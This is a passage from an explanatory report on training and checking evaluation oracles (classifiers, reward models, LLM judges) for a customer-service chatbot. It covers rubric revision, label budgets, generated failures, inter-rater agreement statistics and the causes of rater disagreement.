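The chatbot company's training data could therefore mix one rater's earlier and later standards. The rater can relabel the early replies, as some participants did. The company should have the held-out labels updated too, or it will measure the oracle against a standard the rater has abandoned. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. This may reduce the problem, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions.

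#### GrowLoop

In GrowLoop, language models revise the rubric themselves. Lin and colleagues built it to judge how human a chatbot sounds. Three experts rated 200 replies in 50 conversations as fatal, poor or good, and a language model drafted a rubric from their ratings. An LLM judge then scored the replies with the rubric, and the system compared the judge's scores with the experts'. A language model looked for a common cause of the mismatches and edited the rubric, and the system repeated the process with the new version.

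Each edit had to fix other mismatches of the same type, not just the one that prompted it. Every addition also required a deletion, so the rubric could not grow into a list of special cases. For the quality part of the rubric, ten rounds raised agreement with the experts from 65% to 87%.

One of the resulting rules is to judge the length of a reply by what the user asked for, not by what is relevant to the topic. None of the experts had written this down, but they preferred a single sentence to a detailed answer when, for example, a user needed help in the middle of cooking.

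The complete rubric, which also checks for fatal problems, led to 86% agreement on the 200 replies. This figure does not show how well the rubric works on new replies, because the system revised it using the same 200. Lin and colleagues had also picked only conversations in which all three experts agreed on every reply's score.

For a separate test, the experts scored 712 new replies, and the researchers used only the 51% on which the experts agreed unanimously. GrowLoop had to identify which of two replies the experts had scored higher, or whether the scores were equal. It was right in 78% of 355 comparisons, compared with 58% for the next-best method. When the two replies had different scores, its lead was only 87% to 85%, so most of its advantage came from recognising ties. GrowLoop had also generated the test conversations using its own rubric. The test did not measure accuracy on the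 remaining replies, where the experts disagreed.

Other work suggests that rubric revision needs human labels throughout. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased LLM judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and to neglect safety limits.

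A judge's verdicts may also depend little on its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but fewer than a third did. The company therefore needs to check each revision of the rubric against labelled replies, even when the new wording is obviously better.

### The three methods compared

| | Classifier | Reward model | LLM judge |
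|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | Pass or fail labels on single replies | Choices between two replies to the same message | Labelled replies, some of them used as examples in the prompt |
| What changes | The model's parameters | The model's parameters | The rubric and examples |
| Aim of the changes | Low cross-entropy loss on the labels | Low loss on the raters' choices | High agreement with the labels |
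| Output | Probability of a fail | Score that ranks replies to one message | Verdict, often with reasons |
| What sets the pass mark | A threshold chosen on tuning labels | Extra pass or fail labels, or an anchor reply | The rubric and examples |
| If the company changes its standard | Relabel and retrain | Collect new comparisons and retrain | Edit the rubric and check it on new labels |

A classifier or an LLM judge is the more direct choice for pass or fail verdicts. A reward model is more useful when the chatbot writes several replies and the company wants to send the best one.

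### How many labels are needed?

An LLM judge can improve with very few labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of labelled examples in the prompt from zero to fifteen, and in most cases results changed little beyond three to five. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a language model writes a program that grades search results. Sixteen labels per search topic raised agreement with human raters by 0.10 to 0.17, though the choice of passages to label mattered more than their number. More than half of this gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels likely helped because they showed where the raters placed the boundaries between grades, which the written guidelines did not define exactly.

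A fine-tuned classifier needs more labels than a prompt does. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared prompts with small fine-tuned models at sorting tweets and customer complaints. With five labels per category, a prompt containing examples was right 74% of the time and a fine-tuned model 53%. With 80 to 100 labels per category, the fine-tuned model had almost caught up, and its results ranged from 1.2 points better to 5.5 points worse than a prompt's.

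*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) made a broader comparison, taking text-classification tasks from 24 published papers and replacing each paper's method with a model that answers questions without being trained on the task. With no labels, the model matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Where it fell short, the most common reason was that the raters followed a convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, raters had also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. A model could misread the chatbot company's "fail" label in the same way if the raters fail every reply that offers a refund.

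Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much of the gap to the published method they could close on 13 tasks, using 500 training labels and several hundred tuning labels. Improving the questions closed 72% of the gap on the median task. Fine-tuning a small language model closed 59%, and fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. They had seen test results for eight of the tasks while developing their way of improving questions, which could have inflated the 72% figure. But the median was also 72% on the five tasks they added afterwards.

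The company also needs labels to measure the finished oracle. If the oracle agrees with the raters on about 80% of replies, a random sample of 250 held-out labels gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, provided the company fixes the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose margin stays valid even if testers keep checking the result and stop when they like, but the method needed about 870 labels for the same precision on a set of chatbot comparisons.

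Once the company has an LLM judge, it can combine the judge's verdicts with human labels to estimate, for example, the chatbot's overall pass rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates that a reasonably accurate judge makes each human label worth about one and a half labels without a judge. The company still needs human labels to correct the judge's bias, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out.

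### Can generated failures replace human labels?

If the chatbot rarely fails, raters have to read many good replies to find a few bad ones. The company could instead have a language model write bad replies. *RightDiff* (2026) does something similar with computer code, training a reward model partly on pairs of programs in which one version contains a deliberately inserted bug. The people who built these pairs removed clues such as comments about the error, so that the model could not identify the broken version by its style.

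*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* shows that generated failures can themselves be faulty. A language model wrote a correct and a wrong answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and three LLM judges had to pick the correct one. One judge was right only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. This result had already appeared in a smaller sample, and a further experiment seemed to explain it, but someone then read 20 of the wrong answers and found that none was usable.

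The program had a limit of five tokens (pieces of words) meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts, but it mistakenly applied the limit to the generated answers too. The wrong answers averaged about two words, and 12% were exact copies of the correct ones. After the limit was fixed, the same judge was right on all 80 items in a new test.

Such faults are easier to find when a simple rule produces the bad answer. In a second experiment, a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences was deliberately written to leave 20 unchanged. Comparing the text before and after revealed all 20. When a language model writes the failures, the paper recommends reading 15 to 20 of them before calculating any statistics. If 30% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 13 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 10% are faulty, the same chance requires a sample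 of 44.

The study was about testing judges, and it did not train an oracle on generated failures. Generated failures should work best where the error is clear-cut. For example, the company can change the delivery date in a good reply and use the result to train the oracle or to check that it catches the error. Tact is harder to cover this way. A language model told to write a rude reply will probably write one that any rater would fail, and such replies won't help much in deciding whether a slightly stiff apology is acceptable. For that, the company needs labels on real replies near the borderline, where its raters are most likely to disagree.

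## How much do human raters disagree, and how is it measured?

Suppose two raters label the same replies as pass or fail. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percentage agreement, the share of replies to which both gave the same label. This number can be high even when the labels are meaningless. If each rater passed a random 90% of the replies without reading them, they would still agree on about 82%.

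Several coefficients correct for the agreement expected by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) reviews the common ones and explains which kind of label each one suits.

### Cohen's kappa and rare failures

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items and choose one category for each. Its formula is

*κ* = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e).

Here *P*o is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and *P*e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

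The table shows invented labels for 100 replies from a finished chatbot, which rarely fails, and 100 from a prototype, which fails about half the time.

| | Finished chatbot | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 80 | 45 |
| Both raters fail | 5 | 40 |
| Only rater A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
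| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rater A passes 90% of the finished chatbot's replies and rater B passes 85%. If their labels were unrelated, both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the replies and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. The raters' actual agreement is 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 22, and 7/22 is 0.32. For the prototype, chance agreement is only 50%, and actual agreement is 35 points above it out of a possible 50, which gives 0.70.

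Rare failures lower kappa because two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. But the finished chatbot's low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which replies failed. Of the 20 replies that at least one rater failed, both raters failed only five. For the prototype, both failed 40 out of 55. An oracle trained on the finished chatbot's labels would get little consistent evidence of what a failure looks like.

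*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar contrast in labels for social media posts. Raters agreed on more than 97% of posts when looking for either scams or adult content, but average kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content.

With few items, kappa can be almost meaningless. In *ragR* (2026), two raters checked whether sources supported 30 statements and disagreed on only one. Kappa was still 0, because one rater had marked every statement as supported, which makes chance agreement equal to actual agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores on the form of legal summaries, although 79% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by more than one point. Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

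Some studies therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. AC1 is 0.81 for the finished chatbot and 0.70 for the prototype, which reverses their order under kappa. AC1 gives more credit for agreeing that most replies are fine, while kappa depends more on whether the raters pick out the same failures. If a study reports only AC1, a high value could hide disagreement about the failures that an oracle has to catch.

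Another option is to treat one rater's labels as predictions of the other's. *ClinConsensus* (2026) does this for physicians who graded medical answers. It calculates an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, separately for each label and averages the two scores. For the finished chatbot, F1 is 91% for passes but 40% for fails, so the average is 66%. For the prototype, the average is 85%.

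A widely used scale from 1977 describes a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". On this scale, agreement is fair for the finished chatbot and substantial for the prototype, even though the raters disagreed on 15 replies for each. James notes that not all researchers accept such cut-offs, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. With 100 replies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.58 for the finished chatbot and from 0.56 to 0.84 for the prototype. The company would need many more labels to estimate agreement on the finished chatbot precisely.

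### More raters and longer scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, provided every item has the same number of labels. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs who agree. If two raters pass a reply and a third fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is one-third. The calculation averages these shares over all items and then corrects for chance with the same formula.

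For scores, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a four-point difference receives 16 times the penalty of a one-point difference. Two raters who often differ by one point can still have a high weighted kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

*α* = 1 − *D*o / *D*e.

*D*o is the observed disagreement, and *D*e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. The finished chatbot's raters disagreed on 15% of replies. They gave 175 passes and 25 fails in total, and two labels drawn at random from these would differ about 22% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22, or 0.32, almost the same as Cohen's kappa. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with scores as well as categories, and when each rater has labelled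 only some of the items.

These coefficients normally assume one label per item. If raters can tag a reply as both rude and inaccurate, the company can measure agreement on each tag separately. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) does this for emotions in a novel. Missing labels can also affect measured agreement. One of the study's three raters left about 90% of the sentences blank. This rater's average F1 with each of the others was about 0.08 when the researchers counted the blanks as "no emotion", but between 0.38 and 0.40 on the sentences the rater had labelled.

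Some studies report correlations, which measure whether raters' scores rise and fall together. A rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague never agrees with them, but their correlation is 1. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 generated responses and reports an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. It also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, but this describes the average of all nine raters' scores, and averages are more reliable than individual scores. If one person's scores had a reliability of 0.5, the average of nine such scores would have a reliability of 0.9.

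### Measured disagreement about generated content

Early collections of human preferences often could not show disagreement. HelpSteer, released in 2023 to train reward models, had only one rater per reply. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used at least three. Its first helpfulness labels had a weighted kappa of only 0.47. Clearer guidelines and stricter quality control raised it to 0.71, and removing replies with large disagreements raised it to 0.79. By then, the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of the labels.

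Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored HelpSteer2's high-disagreement items and compared raters' preferences between pairs of replies. They inferred each preference from the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores. Weighted kappa was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a collection in which people compared replies directly. Raters preferred different replies in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref pair has labels from two people with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowd workers.

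By contrast, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 overall and 0.90 for replies about code. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept only the three that agreed most closely, and then dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. Suppose five raters score a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative scores favour reply A and positive scores favour reply B. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so a three-to-two split becomes unanimous. The code figure therefore measures agreement after filtering, and does not show that programmers rarely disagree about code.

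Experts also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels from physicians who judged whether chatbot answers met specific medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.37. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about seeking more context.

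*GDPval* (2025) measures agreement on professional work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compared work by language models with work by people in the same occupation, taking an average of 109 minutes to assess each task. They agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Tossing a coin would give 50%. When other experts rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

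Two other studies in the table concern narrower judgements. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) asked people to check generated forecasting questions for qualities such as objectivity and public interest. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) covers songs that, like the novel, were made by people rather than generated, but it shows how raters judge toxicity and creative work.

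| Source | Content | Raters and items | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | General chatbot replies (MultiPref) | 227 raters, 4 per pair; about 10,000 pairs | Comparison, with ties | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | General chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) | About 1,000 raters, 3–5 per pair; about 12,000 pairs | Difference between two scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
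| Wang and colleagues | Replies about code (HelpSteer3) | 3–5 raters per pair; 8,857 pairs | Comparison with six options, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.90, after filtering |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | At least 2 experts per item; 208 tasks | Better, worse or tie | 71%, with half credit for ties |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medical answers | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case; 29,511 cases | Criterion met or not met | 77.5% of cases without a split; kappa about 0.37 |
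| Dai and colleagues | Forecasting questions | 4 raters; 60 questions | Seven criteria, each scored 0 to 2 | Fleiss' kappa 0.26 |
| *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* | Toxicity in human-made songs | 4 raters; 158 segments | Toxicity label | Fleiss' kappa 0.65 |
| Ohman and Koufakou | Emotions in a human-written novel | 3 raters; 1,677 sentences | Each of eight emotions present or absent | Alpha 0.09 to 0.28 |

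The rows do not rank the tasks, because they use different coefficients and the researchers filtered some of the data much more heavily than the rest. The novel's low figures are also partly due to the rater who left most sentences blank.

Differences within one study are more informative than differences between studies, because the raters and the material stay the same. In the song study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.65 for toxicity, 0.57 for its severity and 0.25 for sentiment. Severity and sentiment require more interpretation than profanity, which is visible in the words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar pattern when people rated how alike two generated responses were. The correlation between raters was 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning.

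Agreement on toxicity is moderate in most datasets. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of rater training and cites values of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier datasets.

Agreement also depends on the outputs being judged. In HelpSteer2, the first labels for coherence had a weighted kappa of only 0.17, far below the kappa for helpfulness. As with the finished chatbot, this is probably because most replies were good. Their average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4 in the final data. In GDPval, experts agreed most about work by weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from human work. A company's raters may therefore agree less as its chatbot improves, even if their standards stay the same.

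### Pass or fail, scores and comparisons

Raters often agree more on simpler scales because these hide small differences. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a language model's answers on a five-level rubric. The paper gives their kappa as 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another. After the researchers merged the five levels into two, kappa was 0.68. Merging will help less if many outputs lie near the pass mark, because a one-point difference there becomes a full disagreement.

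Raters may also agree more when the questions are more specific. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of replies. Agreement on each pair ranged from 40% to 100% when they judged which reply was better overall, and from 58% to 100% when they judged single qualities. The researchers picked nearly all the pairs because language models disagreed about them, so these ranges do not describe typical replies.

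When raters compare outputs, measured agreement depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas written by AI systems. Two raters gave the same answer 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one chose an idea and the other called it a tie. Agreement would therefore be 44% if only exact matches count, 90% if only opposite choices count as disagreement, and 67% if cases where only one rater called a tie get half credit, as in GDPval.

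Agreement was lower in MultiPref, where raters compared replies directly, than in HelpSteer2, where they scored them. But the raters, prompts and quality control also differed, so the table does not show whether comparisons are more reliable than scores. To find out which format works better for its chatbot, the company would have to give the same raters the same replies in both formats.

### When raters disagree with themselves

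These figures compare labels from different people, but a single rater may also label the same reply differently at another time. Researchers measure this with a test–retest study, in which people label some items twice without seeing their earlier answers. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers rarely report this consistency.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most preference datasets cannot show whether raters agree with themselves, because raters seldom see the same output twice. One exception is PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers were looking for such inconsistencies, so the example does not show how common they are.

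*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test–retest study of replies that did or did not use a chatbot's stored memories about the person. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of them. The share was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers still used only the "much better" labels to train and test their reward model.

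The participants judged replies to their own questions, based on their own memories, so nobody else could have judged them with more authority. Even so, nearly a third of their preferences changed within three days.

Other judgements appear more stable. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had one professional per language rate spoken descriptions of film scenes for blind and low-vision audiences, written by either AI or people. When the professionals rated some of the descriptions again, the kappa between their earlier and later quality scores was 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. They were less consistent about some specific errors, with a kappa of 0.04 for gaps in context. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the alpha between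 the two rounds was about 0.80.

A rater's inconsistency limits how well any oracle can predict their labels. Suppose a rater has a stable preference between two replies but picks the other one 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. The rater will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same figure as in the memory study. An oracle that always predicted the stable preference would still match only 80% of the rater's labels. This model ignores ties and assumes that every comparison is equally difficult.

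In the same model, two raters with identical preferences would agree only 68% of the time. A company that measures only agreement between its raters could mistake their disagreement for a difference in standards. To check, it can mix some replies that each rater has already labeled back into their work after a few days and see whether the labels change.

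## Why do raters disagree?

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot what is going on with a parcel that is two weeks late. The chatbot apologises warmly, says the parcel should arrive on Friday and refunds the delivery fee. Three raters pass the reply and two fail it. The table gives six possible explanations.

| Cause | Why two raters failed the reply |
|---|---|
| Slip | They clicked the wrong button |
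| Unclear instruction | The guidelines do not mention refunds, and they assumed the chatbot may not offer any |
| Ambiguous request | They thought the customer wanted to know the reason for the delay, which the reply does not give |
| Unequal expertise | They know that the courier does not deliver in that area on Fridays |
| Different weights | All five noticed that the date is vague, but these two care more about accuracy than tone |
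| Different values | They think a machine should not claim to be sorry |

The labels look the same in all six cases, but the company should respond differently to each. It can correct a slip, rewrite the guidelines or check the courier's timetable. If the raters have different values, no further fact will resolve their disagreement, and the company has to choose a standard or accept that both labels are reasonable.

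Causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A rater's criteria may also drift during labelling, as they did for some EvalGen users.

### What raters disagree about in chatbot replies

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed, using pairs of replies from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref on which raters had different preferences. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

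| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
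| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53. Raters also disagreed when the request was ambiguous. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software, one reply described such a server and the other imitated its command line.

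Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual preferences, not from rater error. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the replies, such as false statements, which raters may overlook or judge more or less harshly. No category covers raters who clicked the wrong button. The data therefore do not quite support the figure in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which cites the study as showing that pure labelling errors explain fewer than 25% of the disagreements.

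The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies, without asking the raters. Two replies nearly always differ in length or format, so it is easy to find a plausible cause even when a rater was careless. The three researchers agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. So the study is better evidence of what people can disagree about than of how often they make mistakes.

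However, raters strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Indecision between two nearly equal replies is unlikely to explain these disagreements.

### Do labels follow raters' backgrounds?

With only three or four raters per item, researchers cannot tell whether different groups of people judge it differently. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For each conversation, raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall label "unsafe".

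The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called replies safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

Safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". These experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have recognised risks that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy. Experts can also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to their different professional frameworks.

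*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the 350 conversations, in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The paper suggests that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

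They chose this example to illustrate the problem, and the average differences were less clear. Their full analysis covered 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, some of them in India. Race alone had no clear effect on the labels once they accounted for gender, age and education. Some combinations of race and gender did, and they estimated that East Asian women were 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters were more or less likely to say "unsafe".

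A model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained about 59% of the variation in labels. Adding the raters' backgrounds and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. Background can partly stand in for individual differences when a company knows nothing else about a rater, but it adds little once the company has many of the rater's labels.

Studies of other data also find mixed results. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak link between raters' backgrounds and their labels in DICES but a strong one, especially for age, in a larger collection of toxicity labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between a rater's political ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

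*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, allowing for some raters being stricter and some texts being worse than others. In the two datasets it analysed in full, no background characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words influenced older raters' labels more than younger raters'.

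In a third dataset, the researchers split 4,309 raters at random into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A company that finds a difference between groups in one set of raters should therefore check it in another before relying on it.

Groups can also appear to differ because their raters labelled different items. In one dataset, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to texts with slang and misspellings because they had received more of these texts and tended to label them as not hateful. DICES avoids this problem for its 350 conversations because every rater labelled all of them. Even there, a real difference between groups could come from values, experience or knowledge, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

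### Error or information?

A long tradition in machine learning treats disagreement as error. Each item has a correct label, and a rater's label is that correct label plus some error:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*.

Here *Y* is the rater's label, *μ* is the correct label and *ε* is the error. Label noise means labels that differ from *μ* because of error. On this view, better instructions, more careful raters and more labels per item bring the result closer to *μ*.

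The case for treating disagreement as error is strong where a fact settles the matter. If two raters disagree about whether a reply gives a delivery date, one of them has made a mistake, and keeping the wrong label has no benefit. Slips and misunderstandings also occur in subjective tasks. If researchers treat every label as a valid perspective, they have no reason to correct any of them, and the oracle learns from the mistakes too.

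Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this tradition in their work on CrowdTruth. According to the summary in *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), they argued in 2015 that disagreement can come from ambiguity in the item, unclear guidelines, or differences in raters' knowledge and understanding of the task. Pooling the labels into one hides what the disagreement could reveal about any of the three. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that have valid reasons. Researchers known as perspectivists want to keep each rater's label for the same reason.

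The best evidence that raters disagree for reasons other than occasional slips comes from a task that once seemed objective, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Researchers collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, and raters still disagreed on most of them. If slips were the only cause, a large majority should have chosen the same label for each item. When more than one label for an item is defensible, the item has what is called rating indeterminacy.

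Forcing people to agree can also make labels less useful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement and ended up with a home-video comedy show in the same category as a crime drama, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

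Kraus and Kroll suggest choosing a view of disagreement according to the task, and distinguish three kinds of content. Some content, such as the number of words in a reply, can be observed directly, so disagreement about it is noise. Some, such as what a blurry image shows, follows a pattern that guidelines can describe, but raters can still reasonably disagree about it. The rest, such as whether a remark is sexist, depends on raters' own beliefs and experience. For the last two kinds, they want to preserve disagreement, but only after reducing mistakes through training, short tasks and pilot studies.

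One reply about a parcel can call for all three kinds of judgment. Whether it gives a date is a matter of fact, whether it answers the customer's question is partly a matter of interpretation, and whether the apology is grovelling depends on the reader. The company can ask raters about each of these separately and treat disagreement on each differently.

### Telling the causes apart

Test–retest studies help identify slips, since a rater is unlikely to make the same slip twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated some pairs of responses a second time, in reverse order. Their second similarity scores were all within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Agreement between people was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. This suggests that people had stable but different standards, although one point is a generous margin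 on such a short scale. A rater who has misunderstood the guidelines may also be consistent.

Changes between rounds can have a shared cause too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores were only weakly correlated with each other. When two of them rescored 250 texts, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Independent mistakes would not have brought the two raters closer, so their understanding of the task had probably changed.

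The company can also check raters' attention by including replies with an obvious verdict, such as one that insults the customer. A rater who marks that reply as acceptable is probably not paying attention. But *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that genuine raters sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. Passing the checks also does not show that a rater is right about a borderline apology.

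Identifying careless raters by how often they disagree with others is risky, because it can exclude people with a sincere minority view. Homan and colleagues used frequent disagreement as one warning sign, but inspected each suspicious rater's answers before removing anyone. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating careless labels from disagreement between groups. The method worked well in many tests, but it overestimated disagreement when disagreement was rare and underestimated it when it was common. Some items also had too few raters from the minority group to distinguish carelessness from a real difference between groups.

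Rewriting the instructions tests whether they caused the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of two problems that a rewrite can address. Some raters judged the whole conversation instead of only the model's reply, so they needed clearer instructions. Others marked replies as failing when they deflected a harmful request. The policy did not specify whether deflecting was enough, so someone had to decide that before rewriting the instructions. If agreement rises after a rewrite, the old wording probably contributed to the disagreement, but the new wording may also have made raters suppress their own judgement, as in the television study.

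#### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters' written explanations can help show which labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label how the two statements in each of 500 pairs related to each other and write a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the raters saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who gave it to that pair later endorsed their own explanation.

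According to the text in one item, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. A rater decided that this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, but later rejected this reasoning because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters still accepted the reasoning, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a label that the rater who gave it considered wrong.

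Raters stood by 89% of their explanations, but 38% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the explanations that raters no longer endorsed raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors accounted for some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The 38% is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about. Some raters may also have changed their minds after reading other people's reasons, rather than noticed a mistake.

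### How much does each cause explain?

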